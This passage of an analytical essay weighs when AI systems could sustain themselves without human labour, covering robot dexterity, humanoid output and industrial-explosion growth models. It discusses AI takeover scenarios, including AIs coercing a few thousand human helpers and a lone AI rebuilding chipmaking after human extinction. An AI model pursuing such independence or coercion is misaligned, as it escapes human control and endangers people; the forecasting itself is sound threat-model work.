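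Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the last 1%. She says programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but one broad kind of training then produced coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern as this mental work. That would also answer Collier's worry that nobody has much incentive to automate thousands of obscure jobs far from the chip plant, because one kind of robot could learn them all. The comparison is reasonable, but there was plenty of text for training, and there is no similar record of what people do with their hands.

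Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who writes science fiction, makes a more basic objection in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). He complains that extinction scenarios treat the physical world as if a superintelligence could hack it like a computer and duplicate global supply chains overnight. Just hauling the materials for a machine civilisation around the world would take a long time. He is right about stories in which this happens in weeks. The objection is weaker against Cotra's forecast, because she allows years and expects companies to do most of the hauling for profit.

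### When a few thousand people would be enough

Cotra thinks weaker milestones may be more useful for policy than full self-sufficiency. She asked Lee about a scenario in which a thousand unskilled people keep a population of AIs running. The people would wear cameras and earpieces and do physical work under the AI's instructions, so they would need no expertise. Lee thought something like this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably, though he hoped people would not put up with it. But he thought a thousand was far too few, and at first suggested tens of millions.

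Cotra said she was imagining millions of robots, with only a few thousand people to do the leftover odd jobs. Lee was still confident that the AI would need more than thousands of people, because there are so many mines and telephone poles, but he did not know whether it would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs, and Lee did not object. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, has more than 40,000. If Cotra is right, nearly all the people an AI needs work elsewhere, in power, mining, transport and the thousands of firms that supply parts. The total would be higher if it included the farmers and doctors who look after all these workers.

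The number also depends on what the AIs are trying to do. A small crew could probably keep one data centre beside a dam running for years on spare parts, but could not make a new chip. Tens of millions of people may be right for an AI industry that keeps growing at roughly its present rate, but far too many for one that only has to survive. The smaller figure could matter a lot because, as Cotra notes, once the AIs need only hundreds or thousands of people, they might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers.

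### One AI, a solar panel and two robots

In an online argument, a proponent and a sceptic debated whether an AI could rebuild industry with no people left. The sceptic thought that the power grid would fail within days, and that chips and robots depend so heavily on modern industry that they would become useless within weeks or months of its collapse. If AIs had not automated the economy first, the sceptic expected them to need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

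The proponent replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies and one AI is left, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Whenever it salvages another chip and panel, it can run another copy of itself, and the robots can repair each other and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last about 30 years, and carefully treated chips might last for decades. Home solar systems usually shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful engineer could get round that with car batteries and wire.

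Eventually the AIs would have to make new chips, and the proponent suggested they use electron-beam lithography, a simpler method than the one today's plants use. It draws the pattern directly on the chip with a beam of electrons. The machines are far easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines and can draw finer details, but they are too slow for any company to use for mass production. An AI with no competitors could accept the slow pace and fill square kilometres of warehouse with them.

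The sceptic had been thinking of AIs powered by the grid. When this became clear, the sceptic agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty. The remaining question was whether a dangerous AI could run on such a small machine, since the sceptic expected the first ones to need far more computing power.

Judging by today's hardware, the answer is somewhere in between. A server with eight top-end AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts. An ordinary 400-watt solar panel produces about 70 watts averaged over day, night and bad weather, so the server would need around 140 panels and a large bank of batteries. That many panels would cover a big barn roof, and a large solar farm has hundreds of thousands. Most solar farms cannot run without a grid to synchronise with, so the AI would have to rewire part of one. The thought experiment still works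 if the AI can do that and needs only a few servers. If it needs a whole modern data centre, the sceptic's worry about the grid applies again.

The sceptic's only evidence that the grid would fail so soon was two Reddit comments, but the claim is plausible. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds, even though the usual operators were at work, and it took them until the next morning to restore most of it. An AI could do much of the operators' work because they do it through computers, but it would have more trouble delivering coal or repairing a fallen line.

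Chips would wear out too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 240 times in 54 days, or about one fault a year for every ten chips. At that rate, if every fault destroyed a chip, half the chips would be gone in under seven years. Many faults are repairable, and an AI could run its chips more gently, so they would probably last longer. But it would still have to rebuild chipmaking before its stock ran out.

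The thought experiment matters for the forecasts because Cotra's definition sets no minimum speed. AIs that survived on salvage and took 50 years to make their first new chip would still count as self-sufficient. Lee's forecast is about machines that can replace people across modern industry more or less as it stands, which is much harder. So AIs might become self-sufficient well before they met Lee's standard. They would still need robots that could strip a data centre and repair each other without human help, which depends largely on how good the robots' hands are.

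### What would change their minds

Cotra most wants a detailed map of how AI gets made, showing what people and machines do at each stage. She would start with how automated TSMC and the power stations are. The map would show how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and researchers could track that number each year. If her dates are right, machines should take over more of the work in the next few years. If they don't, or if general-purpose robotics stagnates, she would expect AIs to take longer to become self-sufficient through robotics.

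Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular, tracking their number, abilities, cost and ease of repair. He expects specialised machines to take over 95–99% of many jobs while people keep the rest, so progress in those machines would not change his mind. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would, even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential.

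A simple count of humanoids could be misleading. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 of them in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted them for research or publicity rather than work. The report also fills in a small part of Cotra's map, estimating that factories making ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, not counting those who make the parts.

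Even a very good map would leave some doubt about which people the AIs could do without, because nobody is going to test it by removing everyone. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and it is unclear whether anyone could replace the few people left. Strikes are one of the few natural experiments. When several thousand workers at Samsung, the South Korean chipmaker, went on strike in July 2024, the company said production was unaffected. But other staff kept working and suppliers kept delivering, and a short strike ends before many machines break.

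## Can robots replace human hands, and how soon?

Robots that can walk and pick things up are already on sale, but most of them can't do much useful work. In their interview, Cotra said she thinks the main obstacle is the software that controls them, while Lee thinks their bodies are also a large part of the problem. The answer affects how quickly robots could improve. A company needs only days to copy a better program to every robot it has sold. If the bodies also need improving, someone has to invent better hands and then build factories to make them.

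### A box of matches

Rodney Brooks makes the most detailed case against today's robot hands in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He describes two films from a Swedish laboratory that studies touch. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with anaesthetic, and she fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long to light one. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip.

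Robot companies hope to avoid this problem by training on huge numbers of videos of people using their hands. Brooks replies that learning from raw data worked for speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to record them and knew which parts of the signal mattered. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. A video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. He thinks it is "pure fantasy" that humanoids will match human hands within decades, and expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

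Brooks has a financial interest in this question, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money. But he has also sold thousands of robots to factories, and he reports that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. The usual gripper there is still a pair of parallel jaws, as it was in the 1960s.

His criticism of training on video alone is somewhat out of date. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid whose control program uses fingertip touch sensors and cameras in the palms. Clara Collier mentioned that robots might instead make up for poor touch with senses people lack, much as driverless cars use lasers. Nobody knows how much touch a robot needs, and it may be far less than a person has.

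The films support both sides. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime's experience of handling small objects, so she was much better off than a robot. But losing her most sensitive touch only slowed her down, and slowness is a smaller problem for an AI that can run many machines at once.

### Skilled work with crude hands

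In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that robots are limited mainly by their intelligence rather than their bodies. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and carried out surgery through robots. Some people who have lost a hand use a split hook, two rigid fingers that open and close on a cable, to farm and weld. If a person can do skilled work with such a device, a robot with a similar one mostly lacks the person's mind.

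This is good evidence, although some of these people can feel more than they appear to. The mechanical linkages in early manipulators passed some of the resistance back to the operator's hands. Someone using a split hook feels the cable pull on a shoulder harness, and usually has a healthy hand as well. Surgery is a better example. For more than twenty years, surgeons using the da Vinci robot could feel almost nothing through it and judged force by watching the tissue move. They carried out millions of operations this way, though staff beside the patient changed the instruments.

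Remote control also offers a simple test of a robot's body. If the robot can do a job when a person is operating it, but not on its own, then its software is at fault. Owners of NEO, a home robot sold by 1X, can book a remote expert to supervise new or complicated jobs, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. 1X evidently thinks NEO's body is good enough for those jobs. But Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who finds that remote operators usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrist, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and work to within one to three centimetres. That is enough control to fold towels but far too little to wire a motor.

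Binder also argues that any AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. This is less convincing, because a robot must catch a slipping cup at once, while an engineer can spend an hour on a drawing. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, add that robot models still need training for particular tasks and bodies. They doubt that robotics is a single problem that a capable enough language model could solve.

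His point about redesigning the work is stronger. Factories need dexterity partly because people designed them for human hands. An AI could bolt a drill to a robot arm, so the robot would not need fingers to hold it.

### What robots could do by late 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) reviews how well robots did particular tasks without human control. The figures below come from that review, written for the research group Epoch AI. Many are companies' own results, so comparisons between them are rough.

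| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving varied goods in a warehouse | over 99% | about the same |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | about 60% |
| Sorting parcels for an hour | about 95% | about a quarter |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | about a fifth |
| Folding jeans | 75% | a tenth or less |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | only fragments of the task | unknown |

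Robots do well where someone has arranged the surroundings for them. They are usually three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain suggest that working 20 hours a day makes up for this, but it does so only partly, since a robot at a third of human speed would do less than seven hours' worth of human work in that time. The speed reported for the napkin-folding robot also looks generous. It folded a little over 850 napkins in 24 hours without any human help, but that is about one every 100 seconds, and few people would need a whole minute to fold one.

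At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid spent ten months in 2025 placing sheet-metal parts for welding. Salvador reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, which is roughly one every 50 seconds for less than six hours per weekday. BMW added safety barriers around it. A robot in a commercial laundry worked without help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Physical Intelligence, which makes that robot's software, also has robots packing orders in working warehouses, where people step in when the software gets stuck. Whether a cleverer AI could replace these helpers depends on whether they decide what the robot should do or do the physical work themselves.

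Unfamiliar places are much harder. In September 2026 Figure tested its humanoids on putting away toys, making beds and folding towels in 30 homes they had never entered. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a robot passed only if it finished the whole task, which for tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and no person had to intervene for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to ifeng's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The homes and objects were new to them, but they had practised these three chores elsewhere.

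Figure also tested a version of the software that had the same training on chores but had not first been trained on the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour. On the same hardware, it succeeded only 9% of the time. Software was therefore the main limit for these chores, as Cotra would expect. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the weaker version was trained from scratch, whereas Figure's previous model was built on one already trained on images and text. That previous model did about as well as the new one, but only at a single site where it had trained. A robot can grab toys and towels quite roughly, so Brooks could reasonably answer that none of this shows it could light a match.

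Researchers' benchmarks show the same weakness. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve control programs for humanoids. The program that did best on new tasks succeeded only 25.2% of the time on them, compared with 80.2% on tasks it had trained for. In unfamiliar scenes, no program averaged more than 15.5%. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several general-purpose programs without extra training, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Programs with very different designs tended to fail in the same ways.

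Physical Intelligence's strongest program in that test dated from April 2025, and the company has since released a better one. Its *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that can use kitchen appliances it has not seen before. The model can also fold laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry data, by combining skills learned on other machines. A general-purpose worker would need this kind of ability, though the company calls it only a first sign.

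Published tests of general-purpose robot-control programs usually involve fewer than 15 trials, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). A robot that works 95% of the time has about an even chance of completing 14 trials without a mistake, so a robot with a perfect score may still fail too often for factory work.

### Batteries, elbows and repair bills

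Lee also worries about endurance. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades and heals when it is cut, with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth having, however clever it is.

Battery life is an easier problem than wear. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots last about two hours on a charge and wheeled ones 10 to 20 hours. But most factory machines stay in one place and can plug in, and a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech can change its own battery. Wear is a serious problem for hands, which have many small joints. It is much less serious for simpler machines such as industrial robot arms, which often run for ten years or more.

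Repairs can still decide whether a robot is worth using. Suppose it costs *P* dollars, works at a fraction *s* of human speed, replaces people who earn *w* dollars an hour, and needs *m* dollars of repairs and supervision for each hour of work. It pays for itself after

*P* / (*s* × *w* − *m*) hours

Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that works as fast as a person earning $30 an hour. Ignoring upkeep, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock. At a quarter of human speed, it would need 4,000 hours, or five and a half months. If upkeep also cost $5 an hour, it would need 12,000 hours, or about 16 months, and at $7.50 it would never pay for itself. The upkeep figures are invented, but they show that a robot can be cheap to buy and still a bad investment. The purchase price is probably not the main obstacle, since Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid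 for about $13,500.

An AI that no longer had people to hire would only need its robots to last long enough to do more work than it took to repair and replace them. Their cost relative to human wages would not matter.

### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Even a robot that works and makes money may take years to become common. Starship started in 2014 and had about 2,700 delivery robots by late 2025, a small fleet given that its robots were already delivering lunches reliably several years earlier. Rivière and Denain still classed robot food delivery as a pilot in February 2026, because it was confined to small areas in a handful of cities. The wheeled robots were reliable but occasionally got stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road.

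Waymo has grown faster, but it also took a long time. Google began the project in 2009, and the public could take driverless rides in Phoenix from 2020. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company gave more than half a million rides a week. That is at least twice as many as in April 2025, but Uber's customers worldwide make as many trips, including deliveries, in about twenty minutes.

Waymo's driverless cars seem to be safe. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California barred them from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.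 Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

Lee can fairly take this as support. After 17 years and a great deal of money, a rare situation that most human drivers would understand can still take a whole fleet off the freeway. Manual work may be harder still because, as Alt and colleagues point out, it requires a robot to touch things, which a car mostly has to avoid.

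In other ways, though, industry is easier than city traffic. A robot that drops a part in an empty factory hurts nobody, so it can make mistakes that would get a taxi banned. Driverless vehicles have spread more easily on private sites with few people, and mining companies already run thousands of driverless trucks. Those trucks would probably be more useful to an AI that needed steel than taxis or lunch deliveries would.

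AI that could do general work might also break the pattern. Waymo and Starship each spent years teaching machines to do one job, much of that time on unusual cases. A person who has never seen a road closed by a line of patrol cars can still tell that it is closed. An AI with the same general understanding would not need separate training for every unusual case, and it could use what it knew in many kinds of machine. It might also take over much of the engineering work of finding out why machines fail.

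Robots would still need some practice. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that a robot makes a mistake less than once in 10,000 attempts, an engineer needs to see about 30,000 attempts without one. At the pace of the BMW pilot, one robot working nonstop would need about 17 days, and a thousand robots would need less than half an hour. Many robots could therefore reveal mistakes in common tasks quickly. Finding out whether an elbow lasts ten years would take longer, although engineers can speed up the ageing to some extent.

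Binder expects general AI to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, especially for work done in software. The comparison fits physical work less well, because an AI, unlike a human worker, would need someone to make its hands.

### How many robots factories could make

Denain and Rivière found in April 2026 that output across five types of robot was doubling about every three years on average, though the rate varied widely by type. Output of robot arms, at about 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years, while output of four-legged robots, at 81,000 a year, was doubling every ten months. Output of humanoids was growing fastest, but from such a small base that Denain and Rivière did not expect the pace to last.

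If humanoid robot output kept doubling every six months from 16,000 in 2025, companies would make about 64,000 in 2026. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. Shipments would have to jump to about 26,000 in the last quarter to reach 64,000, so growth may be slowing a little. But the counts are uncertain. Estimates for the first half of the year in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

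Few of these humanoids do industrial work. In the first half of 2026, 13% of shipments went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, while more than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Counterpoint's total was 22,000, so about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses in six months. By comparison, companies install more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots a year. Even keen customers are cautious. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, and only if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

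If better AI suddenly made humanoids useful, precision gears would probably be the first part to run short. An electric motor spins fast but weakly, so most joints need a compact set of gears to turn speed into force, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of these gear sets. Denain and Rivière estimate that existing suppliers could support about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output, if they sold gears only for humanoids. In the third quarter of 2026, humanoids were being made at about an eighth of that rate, so three more doublings would reach the limit, though gear makers are expanding too.

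Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies did the same, each robot might need at least three times as many gears. An AI trying to act quickly might do better with many clumsy robots than with a few dexterous ones.

New factories are the other source of delay. Once existing assembly lines are at full capacity, more money cannot produce many more robots until companies build a factory, install and test the machines, and train the staff. In China this can take six to nine months, and Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from the start of construction to trial production in eight. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. UBTech opened a factory in September that is meant to make more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil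 Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Making ten million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Wartime examples suggest that money and urgency help industries expand production, but that it still takes time. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War. More encouragingly, Ukraine's production of small drones started in workshops with no proper factories and passed two million a year, although a humanoid robot has far more precision parts than a small drone.

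Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for useful robots takes off at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, they could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Even at 10 million a year, companies would need ten years to make 100 million, Lee's low estimate of how many it would take to replace people. A year or two of production at these rates would be enough for the AI population Cotra describes, with millions of robots and a few thousand human helpers, provided the robots were good enough. These estimates assume that people run the factories, and they leave out any help from the robots.

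## How fast could automated industry copy itself?

The estimates of robot production up to 2030 assume that people build and run the factories. If robots could do that work too, each new factory would add to the workforce that builds the next one, and growth would compound. Proponents of this idea call it an industrial explosion. They can accept much of the embodiment objection, because they agree that an AI would start with little physical power and that industry would develop later and more slowly than software. But they expect repeated doubling to make that power large eventually.

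Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out this view in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough. They expect AI to take over office work before manual work, partly because office work produces many documents that AI can learn from. They also expect robots to improve more slowly than AI. By their figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, whereas robot technology may take one to four years. A company that has trained an AI can run millions of copies immediately, but would need years to build a million robots.

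### From better-run factories to robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the manual work but AI directs them, as in Cotra's scenario of workers with cameras and earpieces. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might produce twice as much, better management might triple the output of firms, and the manual workforce might double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over.

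A tenfold gain in output from AI directing workers looks too high. Binder examined a similar gap in part three of his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more out of the same inputs than the average plant. But management and other factors AI could improve explain only about a third of the differences between plants, which suggests a gain of 10–20% rather than 200%. The two estimates may measure productivity in different ways. Even so, ten times as much steel would require roughly ten times as much ore and many more furnaces, however well an AI directed the workers.

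In the second stage, robots and other machines take over manual work, including making more robots. Factories could do this as a network, each making parts for the others' machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that after full automation the first doublings would take about a year each, although their appendix ends with the vaguer figure of "a few years".

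The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things quickly because small objects take less time to make. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might then double in days or weeks. Their evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Like bacteria, these animals show that fast copying is possible, but not that anyone could build an industry that does it.

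They expect growth to speed up between these stages because products become cheaper as companies make more of them. If robots take half as much effort to make, they can multiply twice as fast. In the American economy as a whole, costs have halved about once for every three doublings of output. Suppose robots follow the same pattern and start with a doubling time of one year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on. These times never add up to more than six years, so the number of robots would become infinite by the end of year six, which is impossible, and the pattern must break before then.

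Under this pattern, the doubling time would fall from a year to a week after about 17 doublings, or growth of roughly 130,000 times. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so that growth would mean about 13 billion of them, which may be possible. Steelworks and power stations start from a much larger base, and if the world's energy use grew 130,000-fold, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other kind of equipment could slow the growth in robots if its costs fell more slowly. The estimate of about a year is therefore much better supported than the estimate of days or weeks.

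### Output, wear and doubling time

The simplest way to estimate a doubling time is to treat industry as one big factory that makes factories. If each dollar of equipment produces *k* dollars of new equipment a year, and a share δ of the existing equipment wears out each year, then the growth rate and doubling time are

*g* = *k* − δ

doubling time = ln 2 / *g*

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Davidson and Hadshar note that American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. That makes *k* about 0.48. If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year, *g* would be 0.38 and the doubling time would be 1.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar just divide 5.4 by 2.6 and get about two years. Both calculations treat labour as free and assume that everything manufacturers make can become new factories, which is plainly untrue of shampoo and breakfast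 cereal.

The mix of industries therefore matters. Suppose an economy has 300 identical machines that work either in steelworks or in machine shops. A machine in a steelworks produces three tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine shop produces one and a half new machines a year, each from a tonne of steel. Growth is fastest with 100 machines in steelworks and 200 in machine shops, which gives 300 tonnes of steel and 300 new machines a year. If 10% of machines wear out each year, the growth rate is 0.9 a year and the number of machines doubles in about nine months. But if only 30 machines start in steelworks, they produce only enough steel for 90 new machines a year. Growth then starts at 0.2 a year, a rate at which doubling would take three and a half years, and picks up only as new machines go into steelworks.

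The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an economy can grow if it has the best possible mix of industries and reinvests all its output. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. Binder calculates it for a real economy using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then adopted the method to study how quickly industry could prepare for war.

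With these tables, the calculation looks for the largest growth rate *g* that satisfies

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is a list of how much each industry produces. *Ax* is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out equipment. *B* records how much equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at rate *g*. The equation assumes that nothing is left for households. With only one industry, it reduces to the earlier formula, where *k* is output minus the cost of materials, per dollar of equipment.

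### A doubling time of about a year

Binder ran this calculation in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using American tables for 2017 covering 398 industries. He replaced every worker with computing power and, for physical jobs, a share of a $30,000 robot, and left production methods otherwise unchanged. In his central case, plants run day and night, as they might in wartime, and stop only for maintenance and similar needs. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.788 a year and doubles in about 10.6 months. If plants keep their present hours, the rate is 0.56 and doubling takes about 15 months.

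Binder then adds several things that would slow growth. In this table, each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at present hours | Doubling time running day and night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining that needs twice as much equipment | 16 months | 12 months |
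| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| Consumption by households | 36 months | 26 months |

Consumption makes the largest difference, and it is the easiest for an AI to avoid, because a paperclip maximiser with robot workers would have no households to supply. Binder's last row uses a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save. His August 2026 essay gives a simpler example, an economy that reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest only replaces what has worn out. Binder thinks it doesn't invest more mainly because there would be no workers for many more factories.

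Worse ores would slow growth only slightly, because mining is about 1% of output. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, miners would need two to three times as much equipment for each tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc, and about one and a half times as much for iron. This would reduce the central growth rate by about 0.02. Oil and gas are a bigger problem. If every kind of mining, including oil and gas, needed five times as much equipment, the rate would fall to about 0.50 and doubling would take about 17 months. These growth rates do not measure how long the ore and energy would last.

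More expensive robots and computers also slow growth more than Binder's essay suggests. Binder writes that a tenfold increase in their cost would have no significant effect. But in his own tables, if robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing power, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and doubling takes 18 months instead of under 11, which is still very fast.

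These figures come from real factories, which is their main strength. Binder got similar results for other rich countries. The figures' main weakness is that they all assume machines can already do all the work, and an input-output table cannot show whether that is true.

### Why robots that pay for themselves in six weeks don't double the economy in six weeks

Binder's $30,000 robot, replacing labour at $30 an hour, pays for itself in about six weeks, but the economy could not double that quickly.

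A robot's price covers its share of the wear on the factory that made it, but not the cost of building another factory. Davidson and Hadshar give the example of a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. A factory's owner might normally spread the building cost over ten years. But if the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories must too, which raises the factory cost per robot about tenfold. Because of this extra cost and the difficulty of building factories quickly, Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate from five months to one or two years, before allowing for savings on human labour.

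A robot also needs something to work with to earn $30 an hour. Once every furnace and lathe had a robot to operate it, another robot would add very little. If its work were worth only $3 an hour, it would take 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, to pay for itself.

In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Even if robots and computers were free, the economy would take about 9.8 months to double instead of 10.6. Most of that time goes into making more machinery, metal, buildings and power stations.

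The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of the argument in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He wrote that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that the number of human workers grows much more slowly. He thought the economy might double every month or so if machines could replace almost all workers. However, a factory can produce output worth as much as the factory itself that quickly partly because it buys materials and power from other companies. Input-output tables also count those suppliers' equipment, which is probably a large part of why Binder's estimate is so much longer.

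### Older methods and cheaper machines

Binder thinks an estimate of a year is too cautious, because it assumes robots would work in factories designed for people. In the third part of the series, he asks how fast industry could grow using existing or past methods. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

An economy without human workers needs no offices, canteens or payroll departments, and its vehicles need no cabs. Binder is most confident about these savings, which alone bring the growth rate to 0.88, even with separate construction delays for each industry.

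Building cheaper machines that wear out sooner would bring further savings. If the economy doubles every year, it will be about a billion times larger by the time a machine is 30 years old, so the machine's last decades of work hardly matter. Binder is less sure how much shorter-lived machines would save. The AI model Claude supplied the figures for how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment, and no measurements support them.

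Binder finds that older American industry could have grown faster than today's if labour had been free. The Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because companies have spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery. That made sense when wages were rising. But Binder estimates that robots and computers could do the same work for about 8% of present wages, and with labour that cheap, an old steel mill with many workers and few machines may be the better design. For each of 97 products, his model therefore uses the cheapest of the methods from five different years. Together with the other changes, this raises the growth rate to between 1.69 and 1.84.

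I-beams and electricity have changed little since 1947, so the comparison is reasonable for basic materials. It is less reliable for machinery, which Binder has to compare by inflation-adjusted price. Old mills also involved messier manual work, so robots may need more dexterous hands for these methods than for modern ones.

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. If new equipment only starts working after a delay τ, and nothing wears out, the growth rate has to satisfy

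*g* = *k* × e^(−*g*τ)

because the equipment starting work today came from the smaller economy that existed when construction began. Without a delay, equipment that produced its own value in a year would give a growth rate of 1. With a six-month delay, the rate is only 0.70. Equipment twice as productive would raise it to 1.13, an increase of about 60%, not 100%. An AI trying to double industry every few weeks would therefore need to shorten construction as well as make better machines.

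An engineer commenting on Binder's post suggested making everything smaller to speed up copying. He estimated that a machine shop able to copy itself would double in about a year with human workers. He thought most industrial processes, though not ovens or electric motors, run five times faster if everything in them is five times smaller. With this and other improvements, he estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. The small machines could build full-sized ones later. His estimate is much cruder than Binder's.

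### Today's economy makes the wrong things

Even if machines could do all the work tomorrow, the American economy could not start doubling every year. Like the example with too few machines in steelworks, it has too little capacity in the industries that rapid growth depends on. It produces many services, such as haircuts and hotel stays, but machinery makes up only 1.1% of its output, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and basic metals make up 0.6%, compared with 6.7%.

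The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the shift would take if people kept their present standard of living. Binder measures progress by energy output, because every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to build. If plants kept their present hours, energy output would take 4.3 years to double. Running them day and night would cut this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays and savings rates raise it to four or five years. The second doubling is faster. If the economy saves half its output and new equipment takes half a year to start work, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

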